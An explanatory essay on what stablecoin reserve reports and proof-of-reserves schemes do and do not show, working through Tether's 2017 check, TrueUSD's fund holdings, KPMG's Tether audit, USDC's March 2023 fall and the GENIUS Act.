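# What Stablecoin Reserve Reports Miss, and How to Verify AI Developers' Safety Resources

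## What does a stablecoin reserve report prove?

When an organisation says it has set a resource aside, outsiders need to know whether the resource exists and whether anyone could use it when needed. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens that are supposed to stay worth one dollar, have tried for years to show both publicly through accountants' reports and cryptography, and some of their failures are well documented. AI developers now make similar claims, for instance that a share of their computing power goes to safety research or that safeguards run on their models. Stablecoins are easier to examine first because the claim is that one sum of money covers another.

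### How a dollar stablecoin works

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one US dollar. Mester (2025) describes the common type as private digital money backed by reserves such as short-term US government debt. By July 2026, the dollar stablecoins in circulation were worth about $308 billion, according to *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC made up over 80 percent of that.

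Suppose a trading firm with an account at a stablecoin issuer wires the issuer a million dollars. The issuer creates a million tokens and sends them to the firm's address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It puts the dollars into bank deposits, government debt and other assets, which make up the reserves. To redeem tokens, the firm returns them to the issuer, which destroys them and pays the firm a dollar for each.

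Economists call this direct dealing with the issuer the primary market. Other holders trade tokens among themselves on the secondary market, and a speaker in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight One* (2026) likens the arrangement to exchange-traded funds. While redemption works, it keeps the secondary-market price close to a dollar. If the token slips to 99 cents, a firm can buy a million of them for $990,000, redeem them for a million dollars and keep the difference. Its buying pushes the price back up. But the firm will only do this if it trusts the issuer to pay.

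If holders lose that trust, the issuer has no good way to stop a run. A bank can stop one by closing temporarily. Du, Sonawane and Watsky (2025) point out in *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* that when a stablecoin issuer suspends redemption, holders keep selling to one another and the price drops publicly (USDC fell below a dollar this way in March 2023). So the reserves have to be large enough to pay those who redeem, and believable enough that the rest don't all try to redeem at once.

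The makeup of a stablecoin's reserves matters as much as their size. *Stablecoins in 2025* (Carapella, Lubis and Vardoulakis, 2026) puts Tether's reserves at about $1.04 per token, of which only about 74 cents was in government debt, loans secured on government debt, or bank deposits. Circle held a full dollar per token in such assets. Much of the rest of Tether's reserves was in corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin and secured loans, which are harder to turn into cash quickly in a panic. These figures come from the issuers' own disclosures, which accountants had checked, but the value of such a check depends on what the issuer hired the accountants to do.

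### Three kinds of engagement

Accountants call a job with defined terms an engagement. They do three kinds for stablecoins, and people often call all of them "audits". The three differ most in who decides what to check and in whether the accountant examines internal controls, which are a company's own routines for preventing and catching errors, such as requiring two people to approve every transfer.

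| Engagement | Who picks the checks | Time covered | Opinion? | Internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The client, with any other named users of the report | A date or a period, as they agree | No, only findings | Only if the agreed list includes them |
| Attestation on reserves | The accountant | Usually one or two dates | Yes, on one statement by management | No opinion on whether they work |
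| Financial statement audit | The auditor | Usually a full year | Yes, on the company's full accounts | The auditor studies them to plan the work; larger US public companies need a separate opinion on them |

Agreed-upon procedures are the weakest of the three for an outsider. *AT Section 201* sets out the rules for them from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The accountant works through a list of checks and reports the results. Those who agreed to the list bear the risk that it is too short, and the accountant has no duty to work out what a fuller examination would have needed. The report must also keep to specific findings. An accountant may write that all the outstanding cheques on a list cleared in the following month, but not that "nothing came to my attention", since a reader could take that for general reassurance.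 The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, has had its own, more flexible standard in force since July 2021, as the Journal of Accountancy explains.

Issuers use "attestation" to mean an accountant's report on one specific statement by management. The most thorough kind is an examination, in which the accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) and then gives an opinion.

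Circle's *USDC Reserve Report* (2024) is a typical case. Management asserted that the assets in reserve equalled or exceeded the USDC in circulation at 11:59 pm on both 29 and 30 August 2024. To calculate the circulation on the first date, Circle started with the total supply of 35,772,944,165 tokens on 17 approved blockchains. It subtracted 1,171,985,832 tokens that existed for technical reasons but it had never issued, and another 79,956,007 that their holders could not use for legal reasons. That left 34,521,002,326 tokens, against reserves of $34,595,053,289, a surplus of about $74 million or 0.2 percent. In the accountants' opinion, management's assertion was fairly stated in all material respects.

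The opinion covers that comparison, at those two moments, under Circle's definitions. Those definitions exclude the frozen tokens, which makes the debt smaller, though Circle might have to honour them if the legal block ended. Circle itemised its government securities by identifying number and maturity date, but reported $3.8 billion of bank cash as one line, without naming a bank. It signed the report on 27 September, four weeks after the dates covered.

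A newer reserve report covers even less time. Tether launched a second token, USAT, to comply with new US rules, and Anchorage Digital Bank issues it. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report* (2026) describes the token's first reserve report, which Deloitte examined. The report shows $17,604,716 in reserves covering 17,501,391 tokens at one second before midnight on 31 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Face Tax-Time Reckoning as GENIUS Act Sets Compliance Bar*, Deloitte said it had not evaluated whether the controls were well designed or working, or whether the issuer was complying with laws and contracts.

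A financial statement audit covers the whole company, including its debts other than the tokens. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's financial position, results and cash flows. *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, a staff bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stresses that auditors working under the rules of the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must be independent of the client and that regulators inspect their work, while a reserve report may come with neither protection.

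Even so, audits are slow. In August 2026, Tether said it had received its first full audit, from KPMG (Kharif, 2026, *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*). The audit covers the 2025 accounts, while BDO Italia still does the quarterly reserve reports, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Read a Stablecoin Attestation*. A holder checking Tether's position that August could therefore use a full audit of accounts that were some months old or a more recent reserve report that covered less.

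An issuer that wants an opinion on its controls can commission one separately. Circle (2026) announced that Deloitte had examined the controls of Circle Mint, its system for issuing and redeeming tokens, over the twelve months to September 2025. The accountants' institute has added a second part to its criteria for stablecoin reporting (AICPA, 2026). Part I covers tokens and assets at one moment, and Part II covers whether controls over issuance, redemption and custody worked over a period. A report on a single moment can't show whether staff followed the two-person rule all year, so it can't cover Part II.

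### The audit regulator's warning

"Proof of reserves" is a loose name for any report or cryptographic method meant to show that assets cover what customers are owed. The PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports*, a warning published by its investor advocate's staff on 8 March 2023, briefly lists what such reports miss. It gives the staff's views and is not a Board rule.

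The first gap is liabilities. The staff warned that the checks probably do not cover what the firm owes, and ten billion dollars in the bank is not enough if customers can claim twelve. Stablecoin attestations cover more than the staff's general description suggests, since Circle's accountants compared the reserves with a count of tokens. But such a comparison leaves out everything else the issuer owes, to lenders, suppliers or the tax office.

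A firm could also borrow money, show it to the accountant and give it back, and nobody reading the report would know. Tether's one-day check in 2017 is the standard example. A related gap is that the report covers only a single date, so the firm could lend or spend the assets the next morning and the report would still be accurate. This is probably the most troublesome gap for holders, because they redeem after the report date.

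The staff added that the reports give no assurance about internal controls or governance. A firm can hold the reserves it claims on the report date and still let one employee move all of them. The staff also objected that management decides whether to publish the results, how much of them to publish, and in what form. (The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on stablecoins, narrows that discretion.) Where a firm can withhold unfavorable reports, a long run of good ones is weaker evidence than it seems.

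Some of this criticism was too broad, and some is out of date. The staff wrote that these reports provide no "meaningful assurance", which is truer of agreed-upon procedures than of an examination with an opinion. Circle's criteria also require the bank accounts in the reserve to be free of claims by others, so a pledge over that money on the report date would have violated them. The staff complained in 2023 that providers followed no uniform standards, and the AICPA has since tried to address this. The points about time and controls still apply in full to an ordinary reserve attestation.

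### The cryptographic version

Crypto exchanges, which hold coins for customers, have tried to replace part of the accountant's work with mathematics. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes an early scheme by Gregory Maxwell. The scheme uses a Merkle sum tree to let each customer confirm that a published total includes their balance, without seeing the full customer list.

The building block is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Change the data slightly and the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. Take an exchange that owes coins to four customers:

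```
                  total 17
                /          \
           sum 8            sum 9
          /     \          /     \
      Ana 5    Ben 3   Chloe 7   Dev 2
```

For each customer, the exchange hashes the balance together with the customer's ID and a random number. It then combines the entries in pairs. Each combined entry holds the sum of the two balances and a hash of that sum together with the two entries' hashes. The exchange repeats this until one entry remains, which holds the total debt, 17 coins, and a final hash. The exchange publishes both.

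Ben wants to know whether the total includes his 3 coins. The exchange sends him his random number and two entries from the tree: Ana's (5 coins and a hash, without her name) and the joint above Chloe and Dev (9 coins and a hash).

1. Ben hashes his own balance, ID and random number to rebuild his entry.
2. He adds 3 and 5 to get 8, and hashes that sum with his own hash and Ana's.
3. He adds 8 and 9 to get 17, and hashes again.
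4. He compares the result with the published top of the tree.

If the two match, the exchange included an entry for Ben's 3 coins in the published tree. Ben needs only a short list of entries even when there are millions of customers, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of customers and adds only one entry to his list.

The design as described lets a dishonest exchange understate its total, because the hash at each joint covers the sum but not the two balances that went into it, and Ana and Ben cannot check each other's balances. The exchange can record 5 at the joint above them instead of 8. It tells Ana that her neighbour has 0 and tells Ben that his has 2. Both sums come to 5, so both checks pass. Doing this at every joint lowers the published total from 17 to 7. Hashing the two balances separately at each joint prevents this, but an ordinary customer would probably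 not notice which version an exchange was using.

Even a sound tree cannot by itself establish completeness, meaning that the list leaves nothing out, because only an omitted customer can notice the omission. If an exchange omits *k* customers and each of them checks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one finds out is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *LPOR* for an exchange with ten million customers that omits 100. If one customer in a thousand checks, the chance of detection is 9.5 percent; if one in twenty does, it is over 99 percent. They assumed these rates of checking and did not measure them. The formula also overstates the chance of detection if the exchange can guess who never checks and omits dormant accounts first.

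The tree covers only the exchange's debts, so the exchange has to prove its assets separately, usually by signing a message with the secret keys to its coins or by moving a small amount on request. As Dagher and colleagues stress, this shows control of the coins but not ownership, because a friendly holder can sign for coins that the exchange's customers will never receive. Two exchanges can also count the same coins in turn, although outsiders would spot the repeated addresses if both published them at the same moment. Like an accountant's letter, the proof applies only to its date. In 2011 the exchange Mt. Gox responded to doubters by moving more than 420,000 bitcoin in a single transaction, but it later collapsed, having lost over $450 million of customers' assets.

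A stablecoin issuer's debts are public and its reserves are mostly private, the reverse of an exchange that keeps its coins on a public ledger and its debts in a private database. The issuer's debts are its tokens, which anyone can add up on the ledger with some help from the issuer to identify those it has never issued or has frozen. Its reserves are mostly in bank and custody accounts, which outsiders can't see and hash functions can't verify, so token holders still have to rely on the bank, the issuer and the accountant for that information.

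### Five questions about a reserve

"Fully backed" runs together several claims that can fail one at a time. It helps to ask about them separately.

1. Does the asset exist? Accountants are good at this one, at least for a given date, because they can ask the bank.
2. Does the issuer own it? A balance in the issuer's name may be somebody else's money on a short visit, and a signature from a secret key shows only who can move the coins.
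3. Is it free to use? An issuer can own an asset outright and still have pledged it to a lender or lent it out, or a court may have frozen it.
4. Can it be used in time? Government debt sells within minutes on a working day. A secured loan may take months to turn into cash, and a deposit is out of reach while the bank is shut.
5. Is it enough? The answer needs a complete count of what the issuer owes as well as a value for what it holds, and the value should be the one the assets would fetch on a bad day. Tether's $1.04 per token is enough if the gold, bitcoin and loans hold their price. If holders wanted to be paid from government debt and bank deposits alone, there would be 74 cents for each token.

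## How could Tether's reserves pass a one-day check?

Tether's reserves passed a check in September 2017 because Tether chose the date, and a sister company moved most of the money into Tether's account that day. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, described these events in the order that settled its case against Tether in October 2021. The *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* covers June 2016 to February 2019, when Tether told customers that it held a dollar for every USDT token and had regular professional audits, though nobody had ever audited its reserves.

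### The September 2017 check

The sister company was Bitfinex, a crypto exchange. Bitfinex and Tether shared owners, a chief executive, a finance chief and a general counsel.

New York's attorney general concluded that Tether had no access to banking anywhere in the world from mid-2017 at the latest, according to the summary in Sandmark's *KPMG Audited a Tether Entity That Was Not Every Holder's Counterparty* (2026). Some of Tether's cash was in an account in the name of its general counsel, who held it in trust for the company. From June of that year, more of the cash went into Bitfinex's bank accounts, where it mixed with the exchange's operating funds and its customers' money.

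Meanwhile, the number of tokens quadrupled. The trust account never held more than $61.5 million that summer, so the share of tokens it could cover kept shrinking:

| Date in 2017 | USDT in circulation (at least) | Most the trust account could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 109,844,263 | 56% |
| 1 July | 214,852,881 | 29% |
| 1 August | 319,398,873 | 19% |
| 15 September | 442,481,760 | 14% |

On 15 September, Tether International, one of Tether's companies, opened a bank account in its own name. Bitfinex moved $382,064,782 into it the same day. An accounting firm compared the cash in Tether's name on that date with the token reserves Tether reported on its website.

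The new account alone covered 86 percent of the tokens. If the trust account was at its $61.5 million ceiling, the two accounts together held about $443.6 million, or just over 100 percent. The CFTC did not publish the trust account's balance for that day, but full backing required it to be about $60.4 million. Before the transfer, the same comparison would have given at most 14 percent.

The CFTC called the $382 million "reserve funds", meaning money that Tether already counted as its own while Bitfinex held it, and did not find that the money went back afterwards. This differs slightly from the one-day loan that people often describe. The dollars probably existed all along, but on 14 September they were in Bitfinex's accounts, alongside money that belonged to Bitfinex's customers. If Bitfinex had failed that day, Tether's token holders might have had to compete with those customers for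 the money. Readers of the accountants' findings had no way to know this.

The CFTC objected that Tether had not disclosed that it knew the date of the check in advance, and listed this among the omissions that broke the law. It did not fault the reviewing firm's calculations.

A one-day check compares balances on a single date without examining how a company manages its funds and records, so it would have missed many weaknesses in Tether's controls. Until at least 2018, staff tracked the reserves in a spreadsheet that they updated by hand and did not always keep current. In June 2016, the chief strategy officer had to ask colleagues how often the bank balance was updated. Tether and Bitfinex also had at least 51 arrangements under which other parties held or supplied funds, and only 22 had a formal contract.

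### Short on 573 of 791 days

The CFTC also compared Tether's cash with its tokens over a much longer period, from 2 September 2016 to 1 November 2018. It counted the cash in accounts held in Tether's name or in trust for it. There was enough cash to cover the tokens on 218 of the 791 days, or 27.6 percent.

The 27.6 percent is a share of days, so it doesn't mean that Tether had 27.6 cents for each token. It also doesn't measure the size of the shortfalls, since a day on which Tether was one dollar short counts the same as a day on which it was $380 million short. The CFTC left out everything outside those accounts, including the cash at Bitfinex and money that others owed to Tether, so on some of the 573 days Tether may have had enough in total to pay everyone eventually.

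The figure does measure whether Tether kept the promise in its white paper to match each token with ordinary currency that it held itself. Tether fell short on nearly three days in four, so an accountant who picked a date at random would probably have picked one of those days.

Tether agreed to pay $41 million and settled without admitting or denying the findings. It maintained that it had adequate reserves throughout, some in other accounts and some in forms other than cash, and had never failed to meet a redemption request. It also told the CFTC that it had kept the reserves separate from its operating funds since May 2019.

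Tether's redemption record is some evidence that it has real reserves. In May 2022, after the rival stablecoin Terra collapsed, USDT fell to 95 cents on some exchanges and Tether paid out $7 billion in two days, about a tenth of its assets, according to its then technology chief Paolo Ardoino in Euromoney's *Cryptocurrencies*. A company without substantial reserves could hardly have done that. But it happened more than three years after the period in the CFTC's case. The record is weaker evidence for the earlier years, because after a theft of tokens in November 2017 Tether stopped redeeming tokens directly for about a year, and customers had to go through Bitfinex. Even an issuer that has met every redemption request may not have enough to pay all token holders.

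### The $625 million transfer

By 2018 the two companies kept much of their money with a payment processor in Panama that had no licence to transmit money. They had no written agreement on how it would handle their accounts. They did not receive all of its statements, so they kept their own ledger of what they believed it held. In April the press began to report that authorities had seized about $371 million of the processor's funds, and Bitfinex was finding it harder to withdraw money. By July the processor held over a billion dollars for the two companies. In August the finance chief wrote to the processor that the companies had "almost nothing elsewhere", and from that month its accounts also held part of Tether's reserves.

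For a second review during this period, Tether hired a law firm to compare the balances of two of its bank accounts with the number of tokens in circulation on 1 June 2018. The firm used information that Tether supplied or that was public on the blockchain. Tether announced the result on 15 October and said the firm had confirmed full backing on a random date. Even if the finding was right for 1 June, it was four and a half months old when Tether announced it, and some of the reserves had since gone to Panama.

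On 1 November 2018 Tether announced a new bank, Deltec, and said that dollars "safely deposited in our bank accounts" fully backed its tokens. That same month it sent $625 million of reserves to Bitfinex, which needed the cash for purposes unrelated to USDT. The CFTC did not give the day of this transfer. According to Sandmark, New York's attorney general found that a letter from Deltec supported Tether's statement, and that hundreds of millions of dollars left for Bitfinex on 2 November.

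To offset the transfer, Bitfinex told the processor to move $625 million on its ledger from Bitfinex to Tether. Tether had exchanged money in a working bank account for a balance at a company that could not pay. The CFTC found that the processor's funds were by then "at least encumbered, but more likely wholly unavailable", where "encumbered" means that the holder can't freely use them. Tether's total stayed the same on paper, so a checker who added up its ledgers would have found nothing missing. Only an attempt to withdraw the money would have shown the problem.

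In March 2019, about four months late, Tether and Bitfinex's parent company finalised a loan agreement covering the transfer. Tether says the parent repaid the loan in full in January 2021. The count of 573 days stops on 1 November 2018, so it excludes any later shortfall.

On 25 February 2019 Tether changed the claim on its website to say that its reserves could include other assets and loans to third parties, including affiliated companies. This made the claim more accurate by promising less, but anyone who still took "100% backed" to mean dollars in a bank would have missed the change.

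### TrueUSD and the label "cash equivalents"

More frequent checks would have exposed the gap in 2017. They help less when the report lists a risky asset under a safe name. The SEC alleged this about TrueUSD, a smaller dollar stablecoin, in its *Complaint* (2024) against TrueCoin, the token's original issuer, and its sister company TrustToken. TrueCoin had hired accounting firms to provide "real-time" attestations.

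In March 2020, according to the SEC, an investment adviser suggested putting some of TrueUSD's reserves into an offshore fund that financed trade, and TrueCoin agreed. The fund's offering document warned that its shares were speculative and suited only investors who could bear losing most or all of their money. The fund aimed to pay out only once a quarter. TrueCoin sold the TrueUSD business to an offshore company that December but kept helping to run it, and the new owner put more of the reserves into the fund. By about March 2022, the fund had received $565 million, equal to 37 percent of the tokens' value.

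The reports compared the total value of the reserves with the number of tokens. One from 2 December 2020 showed about $332.5 million of "US Dollars held in Trust Account(s)" against 302.1 million tokens, an excess of 10 percent. A footnote defined those dollars to include cash equivalents, meaning short-term investments that the holder can readily turn into a known amount of cash. The report did not mention the fund, which did not fit that definition because getting money out could take 90 days. An accountant who checked the fund's withdrawal terms against the footnote would have seen the conflict.

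The reports also valued the fund at cost, so an investment that cost $565 million stayed at $565 million, whatever a buyer would have paid for it. In August 2022 the offshore owner asked for as much of its money back as it could get, and by October the fund had failed to pay on time. The report of 27 March 2023 still repeated the wording about highly liquid investments, but added that the reserves included other instruments to earn a yield. The fund then made up about 24 percent of the reserves.

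By September 2024 the fund made up over 99 percent of the reserves. TrueCoin and TrustToken had left in July 2023, and large redemptions followed. Redemptions alone can produce such a jump. Suppose an issuer has $76 in cash and $24 stuck in a fund. If holders redeem $75 and the issuer pays them from the cash, only $1 of cash remains, and the fund is now 96 percent of the reserves. The issuer then has little besides the fund to pay the remaining holders.

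No court tested these allegations. TrueCoin and TrustToken settled without admitting or denying them. Each agreed to a penalty of $163,766, and TrueCoin agreed to give up another $340,930, according to The Block's *SEC settles charges against TrueCoin LLC and TrustToken Inc. involving stablecoin TrueUSD*. If the SEC was right, even a report updated every minute would have kept showing the same comfortable surplus.

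### What KPMG's audit of Tether adds

Tether had said for years that large accounting firms would not take it on as a client. On 13 August 2026, it announced that KPMG had audited Tether International's 2025 accounts and given an unqualified opinion, the most favorable an auditor can give. Tether International is the company that opened the bank account on 15 September 2017, though it has since changed its name and moved to El Salvador. Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) reports that KPMG confirmed the opinion by email.

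The firm that Tether hired in 2017 compared its cash with the figures on a website on a single day. An auditor who reviews a year of cash flows has a good chance of finding a transfer of $382 million from a sister company, or $625 million to one, whatever day it happened. Tether says that KPMG also tested valuations, counterparties and ownership records, which should catch a slow-paying fund labelled as cash. *Tether Completes First Big Four Audit as KPMG Signs Off* (Pratt, 2026) reports that KPMG's staff also counted and inspected every gold bar instead of relying on a vault's statement.

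Tether says its audited figures show that reserves exceeded liabilities by $6.814 billion at the end of 2025. Roberts (2026), in *Tether has the gold*, argued that this should end the long dispute over whether anything backs USDT. The argument seems mostly right on the narrow question of whether the reserves existed and were large enough on that date. KPMG would have to have failed seriously or been deceived for the reserves to have been largely imaginary.

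Much else remains out of view, because Tether published neither the financial statements nor the opinion letter, as The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* points out. Sandmark lists what the notes to the accounts would ordinarily contain:

- a breakdown of the reserves
- dealings with related companies
- any money set aside for lawsuits, such as the class action over USDT's backing that Tether still faces in New York
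- how Tether International took over obligations to some holders from another Tether company in January 2025

Given what happened in 2018, the notes on related companies would probably interest token holders most. The audit also covers only one subsidiary, not the whole group. Ardoino, now chief executive, says this subsidiary is the right company to audit for holders who want to know about the reserves, because it is the only one that issues USDT. But outsiders still can't see what the subsidiary has lent to the rest of the group.

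Tether's earlier reserve report for 31 December 2025 gave its excess reserves as $6.3 billion, about half a billion dollars less than the audited surplus for the same date. Because the audited figure is higher, this small difference hardly suggests a hidden shortfall. The two reports may differ in how they count liabilities or value some assets. Tether's finance chief said that the audit agreed with the quarterly reports, and a reader with the statements could check how the two figures fit together.

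Tether defends not publishing its accounts by saying that private companies normally don't, but few private companies owe over $180 billion to whoever holds their tokens. An unnamed source in *Tether CEO Dismisses Critics After KPMG Issues First Full Audit* (Le, 2026) said that regulators and banks can get the statements on request, which is some reassurance if they ask.

After the audited date, the surplus rose to $8.23 billion at the end of March 2026 and then fell to $4.11 billion by the end of June, Pratt notes. In its June reserve report, Tether stopped giving a dollar value for its gold and for its bitcoin.

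Tether does not appear to have released the USDT statements since. In November 2026 KPMG gave a clean opinion on the Tether company that issues a gold-backed token, after finding 520,089.35 ounces of gold against 520,089.30 tokens at the end of 2025. Tether announced the result but again did not publish the report or the accounts, according to the Korean news report *테더 골드, KPMG 감사서 적정 의견…22억 달러 금 확인했지만 보고서는 비공개* (채, 2026).

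## Why did USDC fall below a dollar when its reserves had been disclosed?

USDC fell below a dollar in March 2023 because $3.3 billion of its reserves was held at a bank that had just failed, and because Circle couldn't pay dollars to most holders until the banks reopened on Monday. Circle had named the bank in its reserve report but had not published how much it kept there. Unlike Tether, which had moved money into its account for the 2017 check, Circle really did keep this money at the bank, but couldn't access the money when holders wanted it.

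### What Circle had disclosed

On Friday 10 March, the latest report available to holders described Circle's reserves as of 31 January, 38 days earlier. The report showed $43.5 billion in reserves, with about 77 percent in short-term US government debt and the remaining $9.9 billion in cash at US banks, according to *USDC's Fall Below $1 Sent Ripples Across DeFi*, an analysis by the crypto investment firm Galaxy.

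The report gave the cash as a single total, as Circle's reports still did in 2024. Schwartz (2023) reported in *Circle reveals it has $3.3 billion stuck at Silicon Valley Bank* that Circle had said that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology start-ups, held part of the cash, but not how much.

From this, a reader could work out only that SVB held somewhere between almost none of the cash and almost all of it. If the bank failed and its depositors lost everything, each token would still have had between 77 cents and a dollar in reserves behind it.

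At 6:50 on Friday evening, hours after SVB closed, Circle posted that the bank was one of six holding the cash portion of USDC's reserves, which was about 25 percent of the total. An even split among the six would have put about 4 percent of the reserves, or $1.7 billion, at SVB, but the actual amount was twice that.

### From Friday to Wednesday

Du and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Board, reconstructed the run from exchange prices and blockchain records of Circle creating and destroying tokens. The table follows their account, with some times and prices from Schwartz.

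| US Eastern time | Event | USDC price |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 9 March | Depositors pull over $40 billion out of SVB; Circle orders its own money out, but the transfer does not go through | About $1 |
| Fri 10 March, 11:37 am | SVB goes into receivership, and redemptions of USDC climb | About $1 |
| Fri, 6:50 pm | Circle confirms that it uses SVB but gives no amount | Below $1 on some exchanges |
| Fri, 10:11 pm | Circle discloses $3.3 billion at SVB, about 8 percent of reserves | 92 cents on one exchange by 10:40 pm |
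| Sat 11 March | Redemptions almost stop; Circle promises to cover any shortfall | Low of 86 cents over the weekend |
| Sun 12 March, 6:15 pm | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announce that they will protect all SVB depositors | Sharp recovery |
| Mon 13 March | Circle resumes redemptions | Back to $1 |
| Wed 15 March | Circle says it has cleared nearly all the backlog, redeeming $3.8 billion since Monday | About $1 |

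Redemptions peaked shortly before Circle gave the figure on Friday night. Galaxy estimates that Friday's requests totaled over $2.3 billion. Friday's sellers didn't need inside knowledge, because they knew from Circle's report that it used SVB and they knew the bank had failed. Redeeming cost a firm very little if the fear was wrong, and could save it up to 23 cents a token if the fear was right. Some traders may also have been better informed than others, as Du and colleagues suggest.

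The 10:11 post narrowed the possible loss from as much as 23 percent to about 8 percent, but the price still fell. By then Circle had almost stopped redeeming USDC for dollars, and its chief executive explained that US banking hours limited issuance and redemption. Coinbase, the exchange that had helped create USDC, also paused conversions into dollars for the weekend. Holders who learned the figure on Friday night could respond only by selling to someone else. Trading reached nearly $2 billion an hour on Saturday.

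Many holders kept leaving after the price recovered. On successive days that week, Circle processed the three largest redemptions in its history, worth $656 million, $724 million and $779 million. Its cash in US banks fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion on 31 March. Some holders had moved into Tether's USDT, which traded slightly above a dollar that weekend although Tether disclosed less about its reserves.

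The fall spread to Dai, a stablecoin backed by other crypto-assets. Its issuer, MakerDAO, ran a program that swapped USDC for Dai at one to one, up to 950 million tokens a day, regardless of the market price. Traders used it to get rid of roughly a billion USDC each day on Friday and Saturday. Within hours, MakerDAO's voters agreed to cut the limit, but their rules delayed the change until Monday, by which time most of the trouble was over.

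### Two mismatches

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5 percent a year, and new bonds then start to yield 4 percent. A buyer will now pay only about $80 for the old one. The bank still gets its $100 back if it holds the bond for ten years, but it can do that only if depositors leave their money in the bank. SVB's depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day. Circle kept most of its reserves in short-term debt to avoid this kind of risk, but it took on some of the risk indirectly by keeping $3.3 billion at SVB.

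USDC trades 24 hours a day, seven days a week, but ordinary bank transfers and the market for government debt stop for the weekend. Circle had relied partly on round-the-clock payment networks that two banks, Silvergate and Signature, ran. Silvergate announced on 8 March that it would liquidate itself, and New York regulators closed Signature on 12 March. So from Friday night to Monday morning, Circle could barely use the other 92 percent of its reserves either.

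The weekend bank closure mattered in March because holders had a reason to want their money at once, and Circle couldn't show them that it would pay. USDC had been through more than 200 weekends since its launch in 2018 without a fall like this one, so closed banks alone were not enough to cause a run.

### Why 86 cents?

On Friday night, Circle had about $40 billion in reserves and about 40 billion tokens outstanding. Without the $3.3 billion deposit at SVB, $36.7 billion would remain, or about 92 cents per token. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 of the deposit, but that figure of 92 cents was pessimistic because a failed bank's uninsured depositors usually recover part of their money from the sale of its assets. If Circle had lost a fifth of the deposit, each token would have had more than 98 cents behind it.

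At 86 cents each, the 40 billion tokens were priced about $2.3 billion below what the reserves would have been worth if the whole deposit had been lost. The size of this gap depends on which price is used. Du and colleagues give 86 cents as the low, and Galaxy gives 88. The lowest price in the hourly data that Du and colleagues plot is around 90 cents, but those data record only the price at the start of each hour. The largest gap was therefore brief or confined to some exchanges.

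Some holders may have feared for Circle's other banks. Galaxy lists seven, and three of them closed or announced their closure within five days. If Circle had about $8.2 billion of cash outside SVB, a price of 86 cents would have made sense only if holders expected to lose 28 percent of it. That seems too pessimistic to explain the whole drop, even that weekend.

Holders also had reason to fear being last in the queue. An issuer that is short of money but still redeems at a full dollar leaves the whole loss to those who stay. Suppose holders of 16.4 billion tokens had redeemed in full before Circle ran into trouble:

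- Circle would have paid out $16.4 billion of its $36.7 billion, leaving $20.3 billion.
- The remaining 23.6 billion tokens would have had 86 cents each behind them.

So a holder who believed Circle had lost only 8 percent of its reserves could still have reason to sell at 86 cents, a 14 percent discount, if they also expected many other holders to redeem first on Monday.

Buyers were also scarce. A trading firm that would normally buy USDC below a dollar and redeem it the same day now had to tie up its money until Monday and might not get it all back. On Curve, an automated exchange where traders swap stablecoins against a shared pool, traders withdrew so much USDT that it fell to 1.39 percent of the main pool. USDT then cost nearly 1.15 USDC there, which values a USDC at about 87 cents. That price reflected both the shortage of USDT in the pool and traders' estimates of Circle's reserves.

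Nobody can divide the gap exactly among these causes. Fear of loss seems to have mattered more than the delay, since the price rose sharply on Sunday evening, while redemptions were still largely suspended. But the government's guarantee made it much more likely that Circle would pay in full on Monday, so it eased both worries.

Circle had promised on Saturday to cover any shortfall from its own resources, with outside capital if necessary. It would probably have needed a lot of outside capital. Its shareholders' equity was $340 million at the end of 2023, about a tenth of the SVB deposit. If equity was similar in March, nine months earlier, it would have added less than a cent per token.

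*Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* (Roberts, 2023) reported that Coinbase had offered Circle a credit line to guarantee that USDC could be converted into dollars on Monday. The source was an unnamed person familiar with the plan, and Circle declined to comment but did not deny it. The companies were about to announce the credit line when the government acted. The credit line would have solved Circle's timing problem, but if SVB's depositors had then lost money, Circle would have owed Coinbase up to $3 billion and might not have been able to repay it.

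### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, is the first broad US federal law on stablecoins. It generally lets only approved issuers create payment stablecoins in the United States, and foreign issuers must meet conditions before exchanges can offer their tokens to Americans.

The Act limits what an issuer may hold in reserve. Bank deposits are allowed. Morgan Lewis' *OCC's GENIUS Act Proposal* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other permitted assets:

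- US government debt with no more than 93 days to run
- cash raised by selling such debt with a promise to buy it back
- certain overnight loans on strict terms
- government money market funds that invest only in eligible assets

The regulator can approve other liquid federal assets. The list does not include gold, bitcoin or corporate bonds, which Tether holds, or anything like the offshore trade fund that held TrueUSD's money.

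Every issuer must also post a monthly report on its website showing how many tokens are outstanding and the amount and makeup of the reserves. *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?* (Johanns, 2025) says the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report, and an outside accounting firm must examine it. Issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens also need a yearly audit of their full accounts, unless they already report to the SEC as public companies do. Tether's US token, USAT, was far below that threshold in January 2026.

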